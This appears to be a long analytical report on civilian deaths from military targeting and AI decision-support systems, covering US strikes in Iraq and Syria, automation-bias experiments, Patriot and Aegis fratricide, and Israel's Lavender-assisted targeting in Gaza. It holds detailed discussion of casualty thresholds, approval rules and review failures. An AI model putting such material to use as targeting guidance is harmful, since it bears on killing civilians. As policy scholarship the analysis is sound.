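Re-vetting raises r if it brings in fresh evidence. In March 2017, US officers approved strikes on four sites in Tabqa, Syria. They had identified the sites long before but waited to strike until allied ground forces advanced. The sites went through a final review two days before the attack, but the case for one supposed headquarters rested on a single report from the previous October, and the file included a warning that there was no surveillance video of the building. The intelligence on a supposed weapons factory was 10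 and 28 months old and showed that the building had once been a bakery and food distribution centre.

The coalition later accepted that the strikes on the two supposed headquarters had killed ten civilians. It rejected reports of deaths at the other two sites for lack of evidence, but it had little footage to check. It had two minutes from after the strike on the former bakery, partly obscured by smoke, and none of the other strike. A final review was not enough here. A rule that set a maximum age for the intelligence, or required new video, would have forced someone to find out who was using the buildings.

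Rules on where and when to attack affect who is nearby. Bombing an office or a bank at night can spare the people who work there, while bombing a home at night is likely to hit the whole family. In March 2016, planners saw ten children playing near a suspected chemical weapons site in a residential part of Mosul. They classified the children as passers-by and decided that a night attack would reduce the danger to them. One person at the meeting objected that the children probably lived in or near the compound, given local customs about where children could play. The strike went ahead, and the military later accepted a report that it had killed ten children. The New York Times counted 21 dead civilians from one family.

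Officers choose the hour of a strike to suit the building they believe they are attacking, so a wrong entry can turn this precaution into an added danger. If a supposed workshop is really a house, residents will be asleep inside at the hour when workers should have gone home. In July 2016, US special operations forces bombed three supposed staging areas near Tokhar, in northern Syria, shortly before 3 a.m., and reported that they had killed 85 fighters. According to The Press Democrat's *Hidden Pentagon records reveal patterns of failure in deadly airstrikes*, the bombs had hit houses where farming families were sheltering for the night, and more than 120 villagers died.

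The choice of weapon has the most direct effect on k. A delayed fuse can lower it, while a cluster munition can raise it by scattering small bombs over a wide area. In Iraq in 2003, US and British forces used as many as 13,000 cluster munitions containing nearly 2 million small bombs, which killed or wounded more than 1,000 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2006).

A limited supply of less destructive munitions can undermine a good rule on weapons. In a November 2016 strike on an Islamic State vehicle in Mosul, the military used a larger munition than necessary so that it could save less destructive ones for later targets. It also failed to notice two passing civilian cars. The assessor found no breach of the rules but wrote that saving munitions should not be the main factor in a proportionality decision. Forces that find targets faster than they receive small, precise bombs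 will face this choice more often.

### What the model leaves out

The formula gives an average, so it hides errors that recur across a list, such as those from a wrong definition of "fighter". Armies may be unlikely to discover such a pattern after the strikes. In the files that Hathaway and Khan studied, officials visited the site of only one strike to investigate. A former senior US official told them that, when officers had misidentified a target, "you would almost never know". An army that rarely learns of its mistakes cannot measure its own e or r.

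The model also uses the same k for right and wrong targets and counts each target as one person. If officers mistake a house full of villagers for a barracks, they count the occupants as fighters and leave them out of the forecast. At Tokhar, each strike on a wrong target killed dozens of people, far more than the 1.2 or 6 in the worked example.

Repeat strikes add deaths. In at least four cases in the files, forces attacked an important individual who was elsewhere or survived. One was Neil Prakash, an Australian recruiter for Islamic State. After a strike in Mosul in 2016, US officials told Australia that Prakash was dead and counted four civilians killed. Months later, he was caught trying to cross into Turkey. If a lawful target takes three strikes to kill, about three times k bystanders die, and the misidentification rate doesn't reflect these extra deaths because the target was correctly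 identified.

The number of nominations, N, also depends on the rules. Looser rules let through targets that stricter ones would exclude, and they save time on each approval. If the loose rules in the example also doubled nominations to 2,000, strikes under them would kill 10,200 civilians, 50 times the total under the strict rules. Lowering the required certainty to get those extra names would probably raise e as well. Dorsey quotes a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross that algorithms trained on overly permissive targeting rules will bring civilian death and destruction faster and on a larger scale.

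### Iraq in 2003

The United States invaded Iraq without AI target lists, so the war is a test of how much the rules matter on their own. Air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved, as Gordon (2003) reported in *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002*.

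The threshold may have influenced planners before they submitted targets for approval, so a perfect approval record does not necessarily mean that the review was a formality. A senior official at Central Command told Human Rights Watch that planners had discarded many high-risk aimpoints and reduced the danger at others. The official said forces hit 20 of the 24 to 28 high-risk targets on a list that went to President Bush. The official's numbers do not match Gordon's, perhaps because they refer to different lists.

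Human Rights Watch spent a month in Iraq after the invasion and found that the bombing had done little harm to civilians in most cases, especially where planners had prepared the target in advance. The main exception was 50 short-notice strikes on Iraqi leaders. None of the 50 killed its intended target, and the four that the organisation examined in detail killed 42 civilians.

US forces had located some of the leaders through their satellite phones. The manufacturer said that a phone's reported position was accurate only to within 100 metres, so the phone could be anywhere in a circle of about 31,400 square metres, an area larger than four football pitches. In a city, a circle that size can contain many houses, and a precise bomb will destroy the one the planners pick whether or not the leader is in it. A Defense Department source said that Central Command had also failed to estimate the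 damage adequately for all these strikes because it believed it had no time.

This is good evidence that the rules matter, since the same air forces did much better with planned targets in the same war. The comparison is imperfect because leaders move around and many of the strikes on them were in crowded neighbourhoods. But the strikes kept failing long after there was reason to doubt the method. A senior official called the process for assessing strikes "broken" and said it could not keep up with the battle. Halting the leadership strikes after the first ten misses would have prevented 40 more strikes.

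### The war against Islamic State

In the war against Islamic State, the power to approve strikes moved down the ranks in stages. At first, nearly all strikes that put civilians at risk needed approval from the four-star general at Central Command in Florida, according to Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016). From late 2015, many needed approval only from Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the campaign from Iraq, or from a lower-ranking officer, depending on how many civilians were at risk. The White House kept control of the riskiest strikes.

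A directive in December 2016 went further. Human Rights Watch's *Iraq* (2017) explains that it removed the requirement for some coalition troops to have a "strike cell" in Baghdad clear each strike. The Washington Times (2017) notes that the change came under President Obama, the month before Donald Trump took office.

Bombing and civilian deaths both rose over this period. Coalition pilots dropped 3,227 bombs in November 2015, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Airwars, a London monitoring group, estimated that as many as 1,062 civilians died in US-led strikes in August 2017, according to Time.

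It is much harder to show that delegation caused the deaths. Colonel Steve Warren, a military spokesman, said in 2016 that delegation had made strikes faster without causing more civilian casualties, according to i360Gov. The Pentagon's later review of 2015 to 2017 also found that delegation was not a major factor.

The review deserves some weight, but The Cipher Brief's account shows it drew on confirmed casualties, and the military's confirmed figures were poor. By April 2016 the military had publicly acknowledged killing or wounding only 26 civilians with more than 40,000 bombs. The Hawija strike alone had killed up to 70 people ten months earlier. Reporters who visited the sites of incidents the military did accept found nearly twice as many casualties as it had recorded.

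An undercount could hide a rising trend only if assessors missed a growing share of the dead. That may have happened once the fighting moved into the cities, because assessors relied mainly on aerial video, which rarely shows bodies under a collapsed building. Lower-ranking officers were also approving strikes during that period.

Other causes also contributed to civilian deaths. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who later led the campaign, blamed Islamic State for putting civilians in danger. In CSBA's *Pentagon Defends Targeting as Reports of Civilian Death Tolls Rise*, Hal Brands, a former Pentagon adviser, attributed the 2017 rise in deaths to relaxed rules, hard urban fighting and a brutal enemy. His explanation fits the evidence better than any single cause, although nobody has shown how much each contributed.

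The best-known strike of the campaign did not misidentify its target. On March 17, 2017, a US aircraft bombed a building in the al-Jadida district of Mosul to kill two snipers who were firing on allied troops. The bomb set off explosives inside, and the building collapsed on the people sheltering on the lower floors. The Pentagon counted 101 civilians dead there and four more next door. Townsend said in *U.S. probably had a role in Mosul civilian deaths, commander says* (Anchorage Daily News, 2017) that the munition should not have brought down a whole building.

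The officer who approved the strike did not know about the families or the explosives. The Pentagon inquiry found no wrongdoing and accused Islamic State of planting the explosives and deliberately drawing fire. A more senior officer with the same information would probably have approved the strike too. Yet the coalition and its partners had told residents of such areas to stay at home, where aircraft were less likely to see them. A rule that presumed homes were occupied unless there was evidence otherwise could have led to a different decision.

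The casualty files suggest that failing to notice civilians was a bigger problem than mistaking them for fighters. The table compares the cases the US military accepted with what The New York Times found at the sites it visited. Several causes can apply to one strike, so the shares do not add up to 100 percent.

| Cause | In the military's files | At sites reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified target | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of casualties |
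| Failure to detect civilians | A fifth of cases | 37% of cases, nearly three-quarters of casualties |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |

The reporters could find both the exact point of impact and surviving witnesses in only 35 cases, which may not be typical. Still, these cases fit the model's prediction that most civilians die because officers accept or overlook the danger to bystanders. They also suggest that the military greatly underestimated misidentification, perhaps because its assessors rarely saw anything except the video that had misled the targeting team. The military's 4 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 statement that misidentified targets caused most collateral damage incidents.

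Strategy also affects how many civilians die. The coalition's 2017 battle for Raqqa may have killed 1,600 civilians, according to an Airwars and Amnesty International estimate cited in *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022). The two groups verified 641 of the deaths on the ground. RAND examined the causes for the Pentagon in *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts*. The report attributed the harm mainly to conditions on the ground and poor intelligence, and found that US forces had followed their own policies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022).

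Yet RAND also concluded that encircling the city had probably increased the harm, and that relying on air power had reduced the risk to troops but raised it for civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn’t do enough to lessen civilian casualties*. With fewer soldiers on the ground to find out who is inside a building, every later decision about it is less certain, and rules for individual strikes can only partly compensate.

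### The cost of strict rules

Strict rules can get soldiers killed and let dangerous people escape. David Deptula complained about one such case, the missed chance to kill Mullah Omar. The retired officer who spoke to Military Times described another. Soon after the bombing of Syria began in 2014, US commanders had located seven buildings in Raqqa that Islamic State used as headquarters, but did not bomb them because civilians were too close, so the people who worked there could keep directing the war.

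The model can account for lawful targets that strict review wrongly rejects. Suppose it rejects half of the 900 on the list. Strikes on the other 450 kill 90 bystanders, and the remaining wrong entries add 24 deaths, for a total of 114. The loose rules hit 450 more lawful targets but kill 4,986 more civilians. They save lives overall only if each of those extra targets would otherwise have killed more than 11 people.

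A car bomb factory or a senior commander might well do so, but an ordinary fighter probably would not, so the objection is much stronger for a few important targets than for a list of thousands. It also has force when troops are under fire and cannot withdraw or wait for a more precise weapon. Commanders can write exceptions for such cases and keep the general rule strict, but units sometimes stretch exceptions, as they did with the relabelled house and the dubious claims of self-defence.

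Commanders also have to weigh a target's importance against the chance of hitting it. Killing Saddam Hussein in the first hours of the 2003 war might have saved many lives, but the opening strike, on a farm near Baghdad, caused 15 civilian casualties and did not kill him. If planners have only a one in ten chance of finding a leader at home, they should expect about a tenth of the benefit, but every strike exposes the neighbours to the full danger.

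Some of the delay that Deptula criticises could disappear without changing the required certainty. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggests that AI could greatly shorten vetting and give commanders more confidence about who is near a target. That would help with targets that currently escape while staff gather information, but not where the information is already clear and shows civilians next door, as with the headquarters in Raqqa.

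Deptula also argues that tools designed for wars against insurgents would be of little use in a war with China, where there would be thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day and senior commanders would be in deep bunkers far from civilians. Where targets are far from civilians, k is already close to zero and a strict casualty limit would block very few strikes. Most of the remaining danger to civilians would come from misidentification, so speed would be a poor reason to relax the rules on certainty.

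An enemy who knows the rules may also hide among civilians to avoid attack, which gives commanders a reason to keep their limits secret or vary them. But an enemy can exploit loose rules too. A senior US official told Military Times that Islamic State flew its black flags over residential buildings to draw airstrikes and then blame the coalition for the deaths.

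## What human approval catches when targets come fast

How many errors human approval catches depends heavily on how long the officer has and what he or she can look at. An officer who signs each entry without reading it satisfies a rule that a person must approve every strike, but catches no errors. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

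### Time for each target

If software nominates 1,000 targets, one reviewer spending 20 seconds on each finishes in 5.6 hours. At 30 minutes each, the review takes 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock for a day. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on some names in Gaza, although *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong.

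An army that gets more nominations needs more reviewers to keep the time per target constant. A cell of 20 people, like the one in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, would need 25 hours without a break to give 1,000 targets half an hour each. At 5,000 targets a day, the capacity Manson reported for Maven with language models, half-hour reviews would keep about 104 people busy at every hour of the day. An army that adopted the software to save staff may be reluctant to bring them back as reviewers.

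An officer can read a name, a score and a line or two of explanation in 20 seconds, and half an hour is long enough to read the file, check the dates of the reports and call the analyst who wrote it. Some targets need longer. Before the 2015 strike on the villa in Mosul, officers needed more hours of video, which rereading the file could not have replaced. Some reformers propose a minimum review time, but this would help only if reviewers could use it to check or gather evidence.

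Commanders can also give riskier targets more review time. Spending five minutes on each of 800 targets and two hours on each of 200 riskier ones would take about 467 hours, compared with 500 hours for spending half an hour on all 1,000. This is probably better if staff can tell which targets are risky. But, like optional vetting, it misses the mistakes that nobody suspects. Giving a random sample of the "easy" targets the long review would at least show how often staff sort them wrongly.

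### What the reviewer can see

Extra time does little to help an officer who sees only the software's output. Suppose the screen shows a warehouse, the label "rocket storage" and a confidence of 92 percent. If the rockets were removed two years ago, nothing on the screen would show it. Checking the database that fed the software may make things worse, because the officer will find the same old report and take it as confirmation. To catch the mistake, the officer needs a source that would look different if the target were wrong, such as this week's video or a business directory that lists a flour merchant at the address.

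Several people can approve a target and all miss the same mistake. Suppose an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each approve the warehouse after reading the same file. If each of them independently caught 60 percent of wrong entries, together they would catch 94 percent. But if the files contain a clue to the mistake for only half of the wrong entries, all three will miss the other half.

If v is the share of wrong entries for which the reviewers' information contains a clue, p is the chance that each reviewer notices it, and n is the number of reviewers, the catch rate is:

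r = v[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

The table uses illustrative figures, with p at 60 percent throughout.

| | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Ten reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same old file (v = 50%) | 30% | 47% | 50% |
| File plus a new source (v = 90%) | 54% | 84% | 90% |

One reviewer with a new source catches more mistakes than ten people who read the existing file. Even these figures overstate what the group catches, because they assume that each person judges the target separately. A commander who knows that the analyst and the lawyer have already approved may check less carefully. The lawyer may also have answered a different question, such as whether the expected deaths would be excessive assuming the building holds rockets.

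A second piece of software, like a second officer, does not provide an independent check if it relies on the same data as the first. Two models trained on the same mislabelled examples will tend to make the same mistakes about civil defence workers, and their agreement will look like corroboration. Warnings also don't help if commanders bypass them, as they reportedly did with warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

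### Experiments with unreliable advice

Automation bias lowers p, because a reviewer who has noticed a reason for doubt may still defer to the machine. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how readily people defer in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

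The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could mean the deaths of children. The robot's introduction included a warning that it could be wrong, but participants did not know that its advice was random.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Initial accuracy | 72% | 65% |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
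| Reversed their decision on whether to kill when it disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

After the robot disagreed with them, people in the second experiment did worse than if they had tossed a coin. They had little other information, because they could not see the symbol again and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. They also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so they had good reason to switch to its answer. Their main mistake was about the robot's accuracy, and they had no way to discover it during the experiment. A targeting officer who never learns which strikes hit the wrong people is in much the same position.

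Participants did not defer blindly. Those who stuck to their first answer had been more confident in it, and people were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task in which people could sometimes check the advice for themselves. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten pictures with some features hidden and had 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI system or human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their own answer.

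People switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. They switched more often when the picture was harder and less often if they had done well in practice. Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised switching by less than two percentage points.

The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was highest, at 25 percent, among people with some background in AI. It was 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. If the same pattern held among officers, a short introductory course could make them more likely to follow the software. But switching was not necessarily a mistake in this experiment, since the advice was often right, so the figures are a better measure of how easily advice sways people than of how often it misleads them.

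### From volunteers to trained staff

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture had enough information to find the right answer, cadets switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 3.9 percent of trials, while the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent.

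Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the predicted rates of following it were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, but they still followed it about one time in twelve under easy conditions.

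Military training could explain the difference, but the study cannot establish that. The researchers surveyed members of the public from nine countries in 2022, three years before they surveyed the cadets. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft from the start, with 77 percent right in practice compared with 52 percent for the public, although the adjusted figures account for this.

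The study also reports that people in both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This is a poor measure of distrust because, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. It may also include trials in which people already agreed with the AI, because the number of trials is about what it would be if the researchers had counted every easy round with AI advice.

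Cadets have little in common with wartime targeting officers, and the researchers call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers. They say earlier surveys show that some military groups trust AI in theory but have conservative views about its proper use. *Robots in the moral loop* is a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions. Its participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none of those with a robot adviser described following it blindly. These findings are useful evidence about attitudes, but people who express doubts in a study may still approve a target without much thought after reviewing hundreds of others in the same shift.

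Serving staff might do better than volunteers because they know the subject, can ask for more intelligence and may have to answer for a mistake. But the experiments probably overstate how well human review would work in targeting, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's and so had a judgement of their own to defend. An officer who reviews a target nomination starts from the software's answer.

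The advice in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, whereas an officer may see dozens of good nominations before a bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software could therefore make human review worse. Suppose it cuts the misidentification rate from 10 to 5 percent, but reviewers relax and catch only 50 percent of the errors instead of 80 percent. The share of nominations that are wrong and pass review then rises from 2 to 2.5 percent. If the misidentification rate fell to 2 percent instead, only 1 percent of nominations would be wrong and pass the laxer review, so a large enough improvement in the software would still save lives.

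Finally, the aircraft experiments tested only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they noticed a danger when the software raised no alert. This is a serious gap, given how often undetected civilians died in the strikes on Islamic State.

### Patriot and Aegis

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air defence batteries, operated by trained soldiers, appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, but they also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew, as Fox News reported. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response.

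Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, firing only if an operator authorises the shot, or in automatic mode, firing unless an operator stops it. On March 22, 2003, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired to defend itself. The aircraft's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic query, had failed. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the criteria for classifying missiles were also very broad because they covered types from all over the world.

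The crew followed its rules of engagement. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft while following its self-defence rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary lists those rules among the causes, along with the classification criteria, firing doctrine and crew training.

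Three minutes passed between the Tornado's classification and its destruction, nine times as long as a 20-second review. The extra time did not save the aircraft, and the battery's crew may have had few other sources to consult. FlightGlobal (2004) links the battery's "autonomous" operation to the state of its communications equipment, so "autonomous" probably means it was working apart from other units. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later identified a wider problem, which SpaceNews describes as an inability to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other battlefield sensors.

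After the first shootdown, commanders added another check. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how it failed. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then created a false missile track. The officer directing the battle ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F-18.

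The second look added a human step but no second source of information. It also depended on an officer remembering, under pressure, what the order would make the system do. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot at a misidentified track.

CSET traces this trust in the system to the Army's doctrine and training. Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and training relied on rote drills more than judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War reinforced that trust. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 about the dangers of relying on such automation, but could not persuade the Army to change its approach.

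The Navy took a different approach with Aegis, a ship defence system with a similar range of automatic functions. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty.

Yet a Navy crew had made a far deadlier mistake in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, which was fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. Teaching people to overrule software can save lives when the software is wrong, but the Vincennes crew disregarded correct information.

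The comparison is good evidence that doctrine, staffing and training affect how people use similar software. It doesn't show that the Navy's approach is safer, because there were only a few accidents and nobody has counted how often each service's crews faced a false track. The manual also came out three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it may reflect lessons from it. New Lines Magazine reports that in December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile.

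*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set by the time a system is in the field. This is partly true of Patriot, whose automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision. But the Army could have chosen another default mode or trained its crews differently without redesigning the system. Likewise, an army that receives a targeting system with poor explanations can still require current video before each strike.

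Training also has limits. After 2003, the Army taught operators to question Patriot's classifications and added more oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley found that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Part of the difficulty is staying attentive in a job that an Army general described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system.

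Strict approval had a clear drawback in this case. After the loss of the F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission first, and these crews were lucky that there were no more to stop. Commanders working from a planned target list rarely have to choose between getting approval and firing in time. The warehouse is not an immediate threat, so a commander can usually wait for another source.

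### How software could improve review

Supporters of decision-support systems expect them to make decisions better as well as faster. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) quotes Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy defence secretary, as saying that AI can "improve the quality and accuracy" of commanders' decisions. It would most plausibly do so by freeing analysts from collecting data. If Drew Cukor's estimate of 3 percent applied to a half-hour review, analysis would get only 54 seconds. Software that gathered the data instantly could leave the whole half hour for judgement.

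It could also let a commander cut the review to 54 seconds without reducing the time for analysis. The same staff could then approve 33 times as many targets, with no improvement in the catch rate. The review might even get worse, because analysts can learn useful things while gathering data. An analyst who searches through ten reports for one about rockets may notice that the other nine describe a flour business.

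Software can also raise v by giving reviewers information they would otherwise lack. A vision model could search days of video for children, or compare a new image of the warehouse with the one in the file. AI may help civilians most in this role, since no team of analysts can watch all the available footage. Dorsey, who mainly warns about the risks of these systems, accepts that they can sometimes help prevent violations of the law of war.

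Such a tool could create false reassurance, however. Cameras cannot detect families under a roof, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence that a house is empty. Reviewers who see a warning on most targets may also start to dismiss them all. One remedy is for the tool to show what it searched and when, so that reviewers can tell "no civilians seen in 40 hours of video" from "no video available".

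The order of the steps in a review may matter as much as the quality of the model. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think about a decision before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing the recommendation only on request. They cite an experiment in which such methods reduced overreliance on AI in planning healthy meals. Meal planning is very different from targeting, but armies could easily test the idea by having reviewers look at the images and reports and write down what a building appears to be before seeing the software's label.

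A fair test would use serving targeting staff and old files whose correct answers are now known. The organisers would add wrong entries at a realistic rate and randomly assign staff to work with or without the software. They would then compare how many wrong entries each group removed, how many lawful targets it rejected, and how many civilians it failed to notice. Both groups should have equal time in the first round. In a second round, the software group should have only as much time as commanders would allow in war, since much of the expected benefit depends on how commanders use the time saved.

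By a standard calculation, such a trial would need only about 80 wrong files per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 60 and 80 percent. If one file in ten is wrong, each group would need about 800 files, or somewhat more if each reviewer handles many of them. Old files cannot reproduce the pressure of war, so an army would also have to investigate a random sample of the sites it struck, including those where nobody had reported civilian deaths.

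## The Israeli army's rules in Gaza from October 2023

Most of what outsiders know about these rules comes from Israeli officers who spoke to journalists, usually anonymously, and from the army's replies. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published the accounts of six intelligence officers who had used AI to find people to kill in Gaza. In December 2024, The New York Times reported on the orders that set the limits. It interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select or vet targets, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. A Washington Post investigation published that month, and carried by the NZ Herald, drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people.

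The Guardian also described fixed allowances for civilian deaths, in an article archived by the AI Incident Database. The article relied on the same officers as +972, so it does not independently confirm their accounts. The two American newspapers did their own reporting, although some officers may have spoken to more than one outlet.

### Who could approve a strike

Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel on October 7, 2023. Immediately after the attack, the Israeli army authorised mid-ranking officers to order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The army acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules but said its forces had consistently followed the law. US practice against Islamic State was much stricter on this point. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, said he needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike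 expected to kill 15 civilians.

For any strike within the limit, the October order removed a senior officer's chance to raise the error model's catch rate, r, or lower the number of bystanders killed per strike, k.

Junior officers could also increase the number of nominations. One told +972 that he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision, and nobody senior had made it. The army says that operational commanders, never analysts, approve strikes. His account is compatible with that, since he chose whom to track and a commander could still have refused to bomb them. How much the commander's approval protected people depended on how closely the commander examined the target.

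### How many bystanders

Accounts of the army's earlier limits differ, perhaps because they refer to different kinds of target. Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct 7* (2024) gives a previous range of zero to five civilians per strike. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, told the Post that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. A source in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) said that in earlier operations the army had allowed dozens of civilian deaths in an attack on a senior official.

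The wartime limits were higher by any of these accounts. +972's sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter and, on several occasions, more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. An officer identified as B. said the limit for junior fighters fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. The army then raised the limit again.

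The highest figure comes from a strike on October 17 that killed Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander, in the Bureij refugee camp. One source told +972 that the army had authorised about 300 civilian deaths. A resident recalled rescuers pulling out around 50 bodies that day, and the digging went on for five days. The Times found a few strikes that the high command knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians, so the evidence for the figure of 300 is much thinner than the evidence that the army accepted very high tolls for senior commanders.

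For two days, the army also limited the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk. Ynet reports that an order issued late on October 8 set the limit at 500 a day, and that the army then removed it. Army sources told the Times the limit was a precaution to hold down the number of strikes, although officers could also have treated it as a quota. It was the only reported rule that limited the total across all strikes. The army said it hit 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. At that pace, a daily limit of 500 would have kept the average forecast to little more than one civilian per target. Without the daily limit, the total could keep growing even if every strike stayed within its own limit.

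It is unclear how many deaths the daily limit would have prevented. According to UN data, 11,078 people, including fighters, had been killed by November 11, or about 310 a day, so the limit might have stopped strikes only on the worst days. The average was about 0.7 recorded deaths per target. Many bodies were still under the rubble, and many targets were tunnels or empty buildings, so the average for occupied homes was probably much higher.

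### Which ranks counted as targets

In earlier wars, the army used the term "human target" for a senior militant whom it could kill at home even if civilians were there. Analysts had to confirm his rank, find his address and establish when he was home, which was manageable for a few dozen people. After October 7, the army reportedly extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. According to Reuters, officers could now attack rank-and-file fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, not only when they were alone outside.

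The army says its legal policy did not change, because any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target. That may well be right, but the rules of engagement could still have changed. Junior fighters were lawful targets before the war too, and the army did not usually bomb their homes to kill them.

The wider category also created the need for Lavender. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior fighters before the war, so the army did not know who they were. The new rule raised N from dozens to tens of thousands. It probably also raised the misidentification rate, e, because a score based on resemblance is weaker evidence than a file an analyst built by hand.

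B. also said that superiors shouted at his unit for more targets, and that when too few people had high scores, the army attacked people with lower ones. At times the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software flagged police officers and civil defence workers. The list's peak of 37,000 names therefore depended on the score threshold officers set as well as the number of fighters.

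Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If 90 percent of the 37,000 names on the list were right, it would have contained 33,300 real militants: every one of those Hamas members and another 3,300 from Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The estimate of Hamas's size is rough, but the error rate at the peak was probably well above the 10 percent that officers quoted.

### How much checking each name received

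That 10 percent came from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff went through a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases, and the army then approved its general use. The sample was large enough to be useful, since 300 names would give a margin of error of about three percentage points. The word "affiliation" is a bigger problem, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and some of the people counted as correct may have been civilians. The check also could not cover names officers added later by lowering the threshold.

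From then on, +972's sources said, officers only had to confirm that a junior target was a man, for example by listening to his voice. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target. The check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a civilian man. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a fighter had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, which the check could not detect.

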